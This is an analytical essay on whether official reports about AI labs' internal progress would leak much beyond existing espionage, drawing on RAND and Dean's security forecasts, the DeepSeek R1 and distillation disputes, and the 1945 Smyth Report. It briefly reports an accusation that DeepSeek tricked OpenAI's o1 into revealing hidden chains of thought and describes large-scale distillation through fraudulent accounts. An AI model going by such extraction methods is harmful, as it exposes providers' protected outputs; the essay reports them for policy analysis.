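Aschenbrenner made the boldest claim about informal talk in his 2024 essay, Situational Awareness. He wrote that a spy who wanted the American laboratories' key technical secrets could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". He said that thousands of people across the laboratories knew the most important secrets, with almost no background checks and few internal barriers. He predicted that the laboratories would leak crucial breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and there is no good way to tell from public information whether he was right.

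Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and had presumably been to the parties, so his account deserves some weight. But he did not identify any secret that had leaked this way. He also described the articles and rumours then in circulation as "purporting" to contain details of the laboratories' advances, and the same word fits party talk heard by someone who can't check it.

The essay quotes a stronger claim from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. "My own assumption is that all such American AI labs are fully penetrated," he wrote, adding that China was getting nightly downloads of their research and code. This would support the view that disclosure is harmless, but Andreessen presented it as an assumption. The method he described, bribing cleaners to plug devices into laptops, also doesn't involve researchers talking.

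Supporters of reporting can cite Aschenbrenner for a high baseline of leaks, but he wanted to eliminate those leaks. He thought companies could protect their secrets, because probably only dozens of people at a given laboratory needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if many more needed the basic idea. A company could vet the people who needed the details and watch them closely, but he complained that companies had not bothered to.

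### What RAND's experts rated

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal an algorithmic insight and asked 20 experts to rate how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They consulted half of the experts at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and the other half remotely. An attacker in the weakest class is roughly one person with limited security skills, a few days and up to $1,000. In the strongest class, about a thousand state-backed specialists spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation.

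The workshop participants consistently gave human sources the highest priority. They considered former employees one of the few sources that even the weakest attackers could use, along with exposed passwords and badly configured systems. All of these depend on the defender's mistakes and require little skill from the attacker. The team also added "elicitation" to the list it had inherited from an earlier RAND study of model weights. In intelligence work, elicitation means steering an innocent-seeming conversation so that the other person reveals something without noticing. AI researchers are good targets because they like discussing technical problems and often can't tell a protected detail from a publishable one. Conference poster sessions and dinners give a questioner plenty of chances.

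This is expert judgement about what could happen, and the team did not count leaks. A source can be feasible for everyone even if few people use it. The panel also had much more expertise in security than in AI, with four people who had expertise in security engineering and three in human-intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research. The experts in human intelligence may well be right that human sources matter most, but people in their field would be expected to think so.

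RAND gives few real cases to support its ratings. For former employees, it cites only the Ding case, a 2025 American indictment of a Chinese national who had uploaded his employer's technical files. That case concerns copied documents, and Ding was still employed when he copied them. RAND cites no cases of elicitation, which is unsurprising because the victim of a successful elicitation may never know about it.

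### Ten kilobytes a month

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) tried to quantify the secrets. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's group about a race between an American and a Chinese AI company. Dean imagines ranking everything a company learned in the past month by how useful it would be to a rival, then keeping the top 10 kilobytes of plain text or code. Dean counts a company as secure against a class of attacker if it has at least a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of this material to that class.

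One kilobyte is about 170 English words, so a company fails if an attacker has a better than one-in-twenty chance of getting more than a long paragraph of its best ideas. Dean judged that the leading American companies would fail this strict test against a fairly amateur attempt, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner. Failing means only that a company could easily lose that much, not that it already has.

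Dean contrasts this with stealing a model's weights. He says the secrets need about a million times less bandwidth, but his figures of 1 kilobyte against 2 terabytes a month give a ratio of two billion to one. A ratio of a million would fit secrets of about 2 megabytes, the length of a long book. The error doesn't weaken his argument, since the correct ratio is two thousand times larger than the one he states. A company might notice terabytes leaving a data centre, but it can't monitor what its researchers remember when they leave work.

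He also estimated that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had fairly broad access when he wrote, and he expected about 2,000 through 2026. He assumed that roughly 0.5% of them were passing secrets to the other side, whether as spies or under pressure, and that the rate would peak at 1% in 2026. He based the starting rate on the number of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. That would mean five compromised employees at first and twenty in 2026. The result depends heavily on a comparison with a single wartime project, and nobody outside the intelligence services can check it.

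Dean ranks information by how useful it is. A status figure would probably not be among his top ten kilobytes, because it doesn't help anyone train a model.

### Who hears it, and how exactly

Almost all the moves in the table above were between American companies. They imply that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic know a good deal about one another, but they are much weaker evidence about what reaches China. Kahn and Goldman write that the Chinese laboratories are not competing for the same pool of talent. That is slightly too strong, since Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese laboratory could offer anyone $100 million, but documented moves between American and Chinese companies are few compared with those between American companies.

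Moves within the United States may still help a foreign service indirectly. When a researcher takes an idea from one company to another, the service can get it from either and will choose the one with weaker security. Axios describes the leading laboratories as a single, tightly connected ecosystem. If that is right, a secret known at three of them is only as safe as the one with the weakest security. This is a reasonable argument for a higher foreign baseline, but it is an inference, and it depends on the service having a source in at least one of the companies.

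Situational Awareness itself supplies another objection. Several people at quantitative trading firms told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation with a competitor would destroy their firm's advantage. Yet those firms keep their secrets and remain profitable. So even a secret that is quick to explain can be kept if the people who know it have strong reasons to stay quiet and the firm takes precautions. This evidence is second-hand, and a trading firm that lost a strategy would have little reason to disclose the loss. Still, it undermines the assumption that a secret short enough to fit into a conversation has already leaked. Both Dean's measure and Aschenbrenner's party depend on that assumption.

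Talk also conveys a main idea better than an exact figure. Someone can explain over dinner that a laboratory has started training models in a new way, and a good engineer may work out the rest. But if someone says that agents now do "about half" of the research, the listener doesn't know whether that means half of the code, half of the experiments or half of the working hours. A formal report has to state what was measured, so its readers would get the definition that people usually leave out when they gossip.

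### If fewer people know

The baseline rate of leaks could fall a long way if the companies took security more seriously. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for insights, each meant to stop one of five classes of attacker. The first is ordinary good practice, such as intrusion detection. At the second, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it, and departing staff go through a structured exit procedure. The third adds formal compartments with codewords, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements. At the fourth, the company restricts foreign travel, requires staff to report personal relationships that might expose them to coercion, and plants slightly altered versions of documents to trace leaks. The fifth bans remote work on the insights and any discussion of them outside approved rooms, and may require staff to live on site, so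 few secrets would leak through social conversation.

The experts broadly agreed that the strictest measures would substantially reduce productivity and collaboration, but disagreed about whether the protection would be worth it. A company that attracts people by offering them freedom and interesting colleagues will not want to restrict where they travel on holiday. Dean expected little change in office security through 2026, then a sharp tightening in 2027, when government involvement and the automation of research would let companies limit the latest secrets to about 200 people and later to about 100.

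His numbers can be used to estimate roughly how a report's contribution would change. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign state, independently of the others, and the state learns a figure if at least one of them does. With *n* people, the chance that the state already has the figure is 1 − 0.99^*n*. Publishing the figure raises that chance to 100%. A confidential report to a regulator has a smaller effect. If 20 officials read it and each is as likely to be compromised as an employee, the report adds 20 to *n*.

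| People with access | State already has the figure | After 20 officials read a confidential report | Added by a public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1 points |
| 200 | 87% | 89% | 13 points |
| 100 | 63% | 70% | 37 points |
| 30 | 26% | 39% | 74 points |

The first three rows use Dean's staff numbers, and the last corresponds to the "dozens" of people who Aschenbrenner thought needed the details of a breakthrough. When 2,000 people know the secret, neither kind of report noticeably changes the risk. When only 30 know it, a public report is the state's most likely source, and even a confidential one increases the risk by half.

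The model leaves out hacking, which would raise every figure in the second column, and it assumes that vetting a small group would not lower the 1%. The 1% could also rise, because a state that can no longer choose among 2,000 targets will concentrate its money and patience on the remaining 30. Dean expected one spy to keep access after the cut to 200 people and lose it in the cut to 100. The percentages are therefore only illustrative. Their direction is more reliable, and it is awkward for supporters of reporting, because the security improvements they would probably welcome weaken their argument.

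However, compartments may protect status information less well than method information. RAND illustrates its levels with an invented company in which a data researcher, Dr. Chen, needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under the second level's need-to-know rule, the team leader sends her a summary instead. Managers pass summaries between compartments to avoid sharing the details, and a figure for the share of research done by AI is such a summary. Executives need it for planning, and the people who buy computing power may need it too. A company could therefore restrict its recipes to 30 people while several hundred still knew roughly how far its automation had progressed.

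Automation may also create new ways for secrets to leak, even as it reduces the number of people who know them. The RAND team warns that an internal coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase can suggest restricted techniques to staff who aren't authorized to see them. A company whose agents do most of the research would have to decide what each agent may read, much as it does for people.

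A company can't protect an insight that customers can see in the product, even if its employees never talk about it. RAND gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Once OpenAI released one, every competitor knew that the idea worked.

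## Reasoning models: papers, rediscovery and distillation

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024, and kept the training method secret. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model called R1 and published its training method. DeepSeek could have done this without a theft like Ding's, because much of the method was already in print and OpenAI's launch had shown that something like it worked. American officials explain it differently, saying that DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of American ones.

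### What OpenAI revealed by releasing o1

A reasoning model works through a problem in a written chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its reasoning model o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

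These scores are status information, and readers had good reason to believe them, since ChatGPT users could try a preview of the model the same day. OpenAI also disclosed some of the method. It said it used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. It published plots in which accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more thinking time per problem, along with the preview model's reasoning on several problems. But it did not describe the algorithm or the training data, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason for doing so.

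Outsiders got a long way towards working out how OpenAI trained o1. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum that first appeared before R1, sets out four methods OpenAI might have used. In all of them, the model makes many attempts at a problem and a "verifier" judges them. The trainers could train only on the successful attempts, score each step of an attempt, use such scores to steer a search through possible next steps, or splice wrong and right attempts together so that the model learned to correct itself. The essay reports that Rush, a researcher whose talk it draws on, thought scoring each step was the most likely method. It concludes that there were a limited number of ways to combine a few known ingredients, and that open developers would catch up.

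A commenter under the essay made the sharper guess that OpenAI had done much of the training on problems whose answers a computer can check. The commenter reasoned from OpenAI's results, which showed large gains in mathematics and code, where such checking is possible, and hardly any in creative writing, where it isn't. In this case, a breakdown of scores did give outsiders a clue about method.

Most of the techniques behind reasoning models had been public for years. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of asking a model to think step by step, a trick introduced in a May 2022 paper. The primer cites work from 2021 onwards on filtering a model's attempts with a verifier, and a 2023 paper on scoring individual steps. The public literature did not show which combination was worth a large investment, and OpenAI's launch partly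 answered that question for everyone.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares this to the four-minute mile. It suggests that once one laboratory achieves something, others realise they can do it too and pour effort into it. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew the outline of the design but not the details, and within seven months built a system that scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

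### DeepSeek's recipe

The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, is the better evidence of where the reasoning ability came from.

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. It gave this model questions with known answers and told it to write out its reasoning and then a final answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program checked each attempt by comparing the answer with the correct one in mathematics or by running tests on code. DeepSeek rewarded attempts for being correct and for using the right format, but not for any particular way of reasoning.

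The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r_i*, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like the correct attempts and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones, within limits that stop any single update from changing the model too much.

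R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 of these training steps, each with 32 questions. Its reasoning also became much longer, and it started to check its own work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not trained it on worked examples of this.

The formula also shows that the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean. The starting model must therefore already be able to solve some of the problems, and another company's model can help with that.

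R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, which it says it made by cleaning up R1-Zero's reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning, trained again on a filtered set of good outputs along with other material, and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly above the figure OpenAI had published for o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though it calls its figure for o1 speculative.

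DeepSeek's paper gives exact details of its method, down to the learning rate and the number of problems of each type. Ding's pages were also exact, but they described how Google's machines worked. Any competent laboratory could use DeepSeek's recipe, so the American companies could learn from their Chinese rival for free.

### Where DeepSeek got the method

DeepSeek might have reached the method anyway. Its researchers had described GRPO in a paper in early 2024, months before o1, so they already had the central algorithm. But the timing suggests that o1 influenced the decision to spend heavily on it. According to Epoch AI, several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch's author had also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after the announcement. This timing is what one would expect if the launch prompted the other laboratories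 to act, but teams that were already close would also have finished at about the same time.

Another possibility is that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking the model into revealing its hidden chains of thought. R1-Zero is evidence against copying as the main explanation, since its recipe needs no reasoning from another model. Other laboratories can test this by trying the recipe themselves. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, Microsoft has since deliberately trained a model to reason from scratch in the same way.

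R1-Zero may still have benefited indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but admits that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that V3-Base may have learned from them. If so, those answers may have helped V3-Base solve its first few problems, which it had to do before reinforcement learning could start.

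The public evidence can't rule out that gossip or a new recruit also gave DeepSeek useful hints. But the most likely account is that DeepSeek had the tools and o1 gave it a reason to use them on a large scale.

If this is right, the most useful thing DeepSeek learned from OpenAI was status information, the fact that a competitor had made this kind of training work. OpenAI published that fact itself to promote a product. A rule requiring companies to report their best internal results might have revealed it earlier, since OpenAI had presumably finished most of the work some time before the launch. Rivals would have learned less from a bare AIME score than from the launch, which also mentioned reinforcement learning and included samples of the model's reasoning. But they would have seen the score jump from 12% to 74% and known that there was something to look for.

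### What distillation copies

Distillation starts with a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. The developer sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves its answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It discards the bad answers, which it often identifies with automatic checks. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved text word by word, just as it would with text written by people. After that it usually continues with reinforcement learning.

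Distillation originally meant training the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Lambert points out that companies don't show outside customers the information this requires, so Chinese developers who use American models have to work from finished text.

DeepSeek's own experiments show how well the technique can work. The company trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1. Epoch AI estimates that these examples total roughly four billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The table gives the results on the AIME and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

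| Model | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of the teacher's ability, and the smallest lost more than half of it. Distillation also transfers style. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model.

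A developer that distils a teacher model into its own student model gets the teacher's behaviour and some of its abilities, but not its training code, the failed experiments or the reasons for its design choices. Distillation also isn't certain to work. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make the student worse, and that the best teacher is often not the strongest model. A developer that relies on distillation alone will have to repeat it when the next American model comes out, because it has not learned how to build one.

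Distillation also reveals little about a rival's rate of progress. Millions of answers from a released model show what that model can do, which any customer can find out, but not what the company's unreleased models can do or how much of its research those models carry out.

The Chinese company MiniMax is a partial exception. American security agencies say it used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and review its own software. A company that does this learns first-hand how much of an AI developer's work a released American agent can do. MiniMax would therefore have had a rough lower limit on what Anthropic could be automating with the same agent, without needing any report.

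### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on February 23, 2026, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026). Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI accused Chinese companies of similar conduct that month, and Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more accounts between April 22 and June 5.

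| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, collected these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026). SCSP warns that the figures are allegations by the provider, that nobody has independently verified the counts, and that the figures cover different periods.

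DeepSeek, the company Americans most often associate with distillation, accounts for about 0.3% of these exchanges. Lambert thought its share was too small to make a real difference to its next model. That may be slightly too dismissive. He estimates 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the other two companies in the February accusation, and at that rate DeepSeek's exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the four billion it used to train the small Qwen models. But the figures cover only Claude, and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models much more.

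On September 8 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI backed the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and had used intermediaries and shared accounts to get around American restrictions. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

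The agencies also said that DeepSeek had used distillation to train R1 and V3, and listed twelve American models that it had drawn on. At least eight of them came out after R1, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so DeepSeek can't have used those to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but they did not say so.

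The list also leaves out o1. The agencies say in general terms that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but most of the specific abilities they name are ones like legal work, creative writing and question answering. The agencies and DeepSeek could therefore both be largely right. DeepSeek could have copied how American models help with contracts and essays while developing R1's mathematical reasoning itself. Its statement that it used no synthetic data covers V3-Base, but R1 also learned from the non-reasoning examples that DeepSeek had used to turn V3-Base into a chatbot, and the statement doesn't cover their source.

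China's government rejected the advisory the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, who called such accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened to retaliate if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The commerce ministry's defence of distillation is somewhat at odds with the foreign ministry's claim of self-reliance.

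### How much distillation explains

Several model developers think the agencies exaggerate. Lambert wrote in February that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in what the Chinese companies can do, and he has since argued that its effect is shrinking. It helps most when a developer is starting to train its model in a new field. The larger gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than a teacher's.

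The Zyphra researcher makes the same argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, and adds that Chinese companies could pay experts to write the examples, as American companies already do, but use American models because it is cheaper and easier. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that ending distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt small independent laboratories most.

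These writers know the work, but they have some stake in the answer. Zyphra trains on other companies' models, and Lambert's team has done much the same with Olmo. Epoch AI gives distillation more weight. It guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold, which would reduce but not eliminate the roughly tenfold disadvantage of many Chinese companies. It admits that its evidence is patchy, since the apparent savings vary enormously between tests.

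The timing also fits badly with the idea that distillation drove most of China's progress. SCSP's analysis charts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score. China's lag on the index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened before or around the time the agencies say the campaigns began, and the gap widened over the following year. Distillation may still have helped, since the gap might have widened further without it. SCSP says that benchmark data can't separate China's own engineering from the effects of distillation.

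The agencies and Lambert also disagree about Kimi K3, a model Moonshot announced in July 2026 that did well enough to alarm many Americans. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data extracted from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5, released only in June, came out too late to have had much effect. A joint British and American evaluation found K3 far behind the leading American models at attacking computer systems, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why. A model trained on another model's answers could well be weak in areas where it has seen few of them. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, notes that K3's cyber estimate rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and a model whose developer had simply not worked on hacking would show the same weakness.

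### The gap between American and Chinese models

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from about three to nine months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

K3 cast doubt on these estimates. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that the American lead might have collapsed much faster than expected. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published, and found that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. SCSP's comparison, which uses Epoch's index, is less favorable to K3, with 158 points against 163 for Fable 5.

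Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year on the index since o1, so this five-point difference corresponds to a little over four months. But progress may have sped up. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed closed ones since January 2026 by an average of 8 points and four months. At that rate, five points would take only two and a half months.

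The lag may have grown since then. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, partly because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag does grow, the increase won't show how much distillation had been contributing, because both restrictions are taking effect at once.

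Chinese companies can stay close behind American ones without learning any of their secrets, so the short gap that people often cite is poor evidence of leaks. Chinese companies do original research, read papers, watch what American products can do and train on their outputs. The Chinese model R1, for example, caught up quickly, and the public record explains most of that without espionage.

A long gap wouldn't show that the secrets were safe, either. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood every innovation in a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. A company short of chips would take longer, however much it had stolen. The published gap is also measured only between released models. If an American company keeps its best model in-house for six months, a rival that is far behind can look close to the frontier.

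The odds calculation used earlier for rumours and reports shows that a short gap is only weak evidence of access to American laboratories' internal research. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that China's developers have regular access to that research, and that a gap of six months or less has an 80% chance of arising with such access and a 60% chance without it. These numbers are invented, but the second can't be very low when there are so many legal ways to catch up. Observing such a gap multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and raises the probability of regular access from 50% to only 57%.

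The gap is even weaker evidence of whether competitors already know what a report on automated AI research would contain. A Chinese company could match an American model four months after its release without knowing what share of the American company's research AI agents were doing.

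## The 1945 Smyth Report and Soviet atomic espionage

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States released a book-length history of how it had built the atomic bomb, written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. By then Soviet intelligence had been collecting documents from the British and American bomb projects for almost four years. No government published an official account of the leaked secrets in any of these AI cases, so the Smyth Report is the closest historical test of what an official report adds to successful espionage.

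### Why the government published

In *The Smyth Report*, a post on his nuclear secrecy blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) separates the scientists' reason for publishing from the military's. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the science administrators who proposed the report, thought Americans needed some basic facts to make sensible decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the report in order to protect secrets. About 500,000 people had worked on the bomb, and many would soon be going home. The report gave them a clear limit, since they could discuss anything in it but could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act for disclosing anything else.

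Groves had learned at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, that local reporters dug up a lot for themselves when he told them nothing, whereas a limited official story tended to satisfy them. He also wanted Smyth to name more of the people involved. According to Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), Groves feared that scientists who felt cheated of credit would reveal secrets while claiming it.

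If Groves was right, an official report can reduce other leaks, and a rival could learn less than if the government had published nothing. In 1962 Smyth, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, wrote that events had proved this judgement correct. But Smyth was defending his own book, and nobody can count the leaks a report prevented.

The British, who were partners in the project, disliked the idea but gave way under pressure. President Truman approved the release on August 9.

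### The rule for what went in

In the spring of 1945, Groves, Smyth and a security reviewer, Richard Tolman, drew up the first declassification rules for the bomb. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific interest. It also had to be safe for at least one of four reasons:

- competent scientists already knew it
- they could deduce it from public knowledge, once they knew that the project had succeeded
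- it had no real bearing on making bombs
- a group of fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a college laboratory within a year

As late as July 31, according to Wellerstein, officials tightened the wording from "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced".

This was a test of marginal exposure, since it compared each fact with what a rival would find out anyway. But it accounted only for independent discovery, not spying, and was applied to each fact separately. Suppose the report contained thirty facts that would each have taken fifteen scientists a full year to discover. Each fact would pass the test, yet together they would save a rival 450 scientist-years. Critics of the report made a similar complaint. They thought the overall picture was the valuable part, because anyone who had it would discover the details as they worked.

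Under the rule, Smyth had to cut the design work on the bomb, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. Wellerstein concludes that the report left out more than it revealed. One chapter covers gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the explosive type of uranium from the rest by forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers. Smyth explained the physics but not how to make the barriers. He barely hinted that the gas corrodes the equipment, and he left out the solution, which was to coat everything with nickel.

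### What the spies had already sent

The first important document to reach Moscow was the British government's MAUD report, which arrived in the autumn of 1941. It concluded that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, says the report came from John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents known as the Cambridge Five.

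Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, supplied much more. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on a book by the historian Michael Gordin, reports that he passed on material from December 1943 until the summer of 1948. The material covered uranium separation, both types of atomic bomb and later the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1944, as did Ted Hall, a young American physicist who was also spying for Moscow.

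Both men reported that plutonium would not work in the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of metal into another as if from a gun. Plutonium would start to react too early and fizzle. The designers had to use implosion instead, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, Gordin said the two spies gave only the basic idea, with no formulas or dimensions. But Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's history of the Soviet project, says Fuchs provided a sketch of the bomb with important dimensions. Holloway also told the Nuclear Museum that Fuchs probably supplied a rather detailed description, and that the first Soviet bomb copied the American design.

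A Soviet intelligence document reproduced in *Rare photos of the Soviet bomb project* (2012) shows how precise the material could be. It describes an implosion bomb with about 5 kilograms of plutonium and predicts a test around July 10, 1945. The bomb tested on July 16 contained nearly 6 kilograms.

### Stalin knew but did not hurry

Despite this information, the Soviet project stayed small until the end of the war. Holloway estimates that it employed about a thousand people in early 1945, perhaps fewer. In May, Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, asked for 400 more. Stalin ordered a crash programme on August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima. By 1951, more than 600,000 people, including miners and builders, were working on it.

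One reason for the delay was that Beria suspected a trap. A Soviet intelligence officer quoted by Carnegie Quarterly recalled that Beria thought the enemy might be luring the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work with no future. The war also contributed to the delay, because in 1941 the German army was advancing on Moscow and a weapon that would take years to build was of little use.

This complicates Kokotajlo's remark that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Stalin did know about the project, but for years he did not act urgently on what he knew. In terms of the earlier odds calculation, the stolen documents did not push his government past its threshold, but Hiroshima, a public event, did. Hiroshima also showed how destructive the bomb was and that the Americans would use it, so we can't infer from it how Stalin would have reacted to a mere announcement.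 But it does show that publicly disclosing a fact can have a further effect even after spies have reported it.

Hiroshima also left the Smyth Report, which came out six days later, with little status information to reveal. Smyth called the bombing "the great disclosure" because it proved that an atomic bomb could be made.

### Thirty thousand copies in Russian

Soviet printers had typeset a Russian translation of the Smyth Report by mid-November 1945. The State Railway Transportation Publishing House published about 30,000 copies on January 30, 1946, and the government distributed them widely to scientists and engineers.

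The Soviet Union treated the stolen documents very differently from the Smyth Report. Beria and Kurchatov controlled them. Only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could see them, after signing a promise of secrecy. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his suggestions came from, so he earned a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. Until the late 1980s, many Soviet physicists believed they had built the bomb unaided, and Gordin describes their shock at learning otherwise.

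Most of the physicists building the Soviet bomb could not see what the spies had sent, but the Smyth Report, the American government's account of its own bomb project, reached even the labour camps. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read a copy over two nights as a prisoner and later lectured on it to his cellmates in Moscow.

Judging baseline leakage requires knowing who within a foreign state has a secret. In the Soviet case, Beria had the stolen documents but an engineer designing a factory did not, so the published report was new to most of the people doing the work. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that public sources supplied most of what the project needed, including how many plants to build and the order of the main processes.

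| Subject | What spies supplied | What the Smyth Report added |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a bomb was possible | The MAUD report, autumn 1941 | Almost nothing after Hiroshima |
| Separating uranium | Material from Fuchs, from December 1943 | The methods and their basic physics, without the barriers |
| Why plutonium needs implosion | Reports from Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos | Nothing |
| How the whole programme fitted together | A general picture by early 1945, from scattered papers | An organised account that any engineer could read |

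According to Schweber and colleagues, the physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the bomb, complained that the Smyth Report showed other countries which road to take. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear scientist, agreed that knowing in advance which approaches could succeed, even if only in outline, was invaluable. But he thought publication was wise on balance, because total secrecy would have led to more leaks.

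The Soviet project's history suggests some limits to the value of this guidance. Holloway says that the project pursued every route to a bomb, as the Americans had, so the list of successful methods did not save it from trying several. It also produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, despite the report's chapter on diffusion and whatever Fuchs had sent. The engineering details that the report omitted were evidently hard to replace.

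### Did the report make the spies believable?

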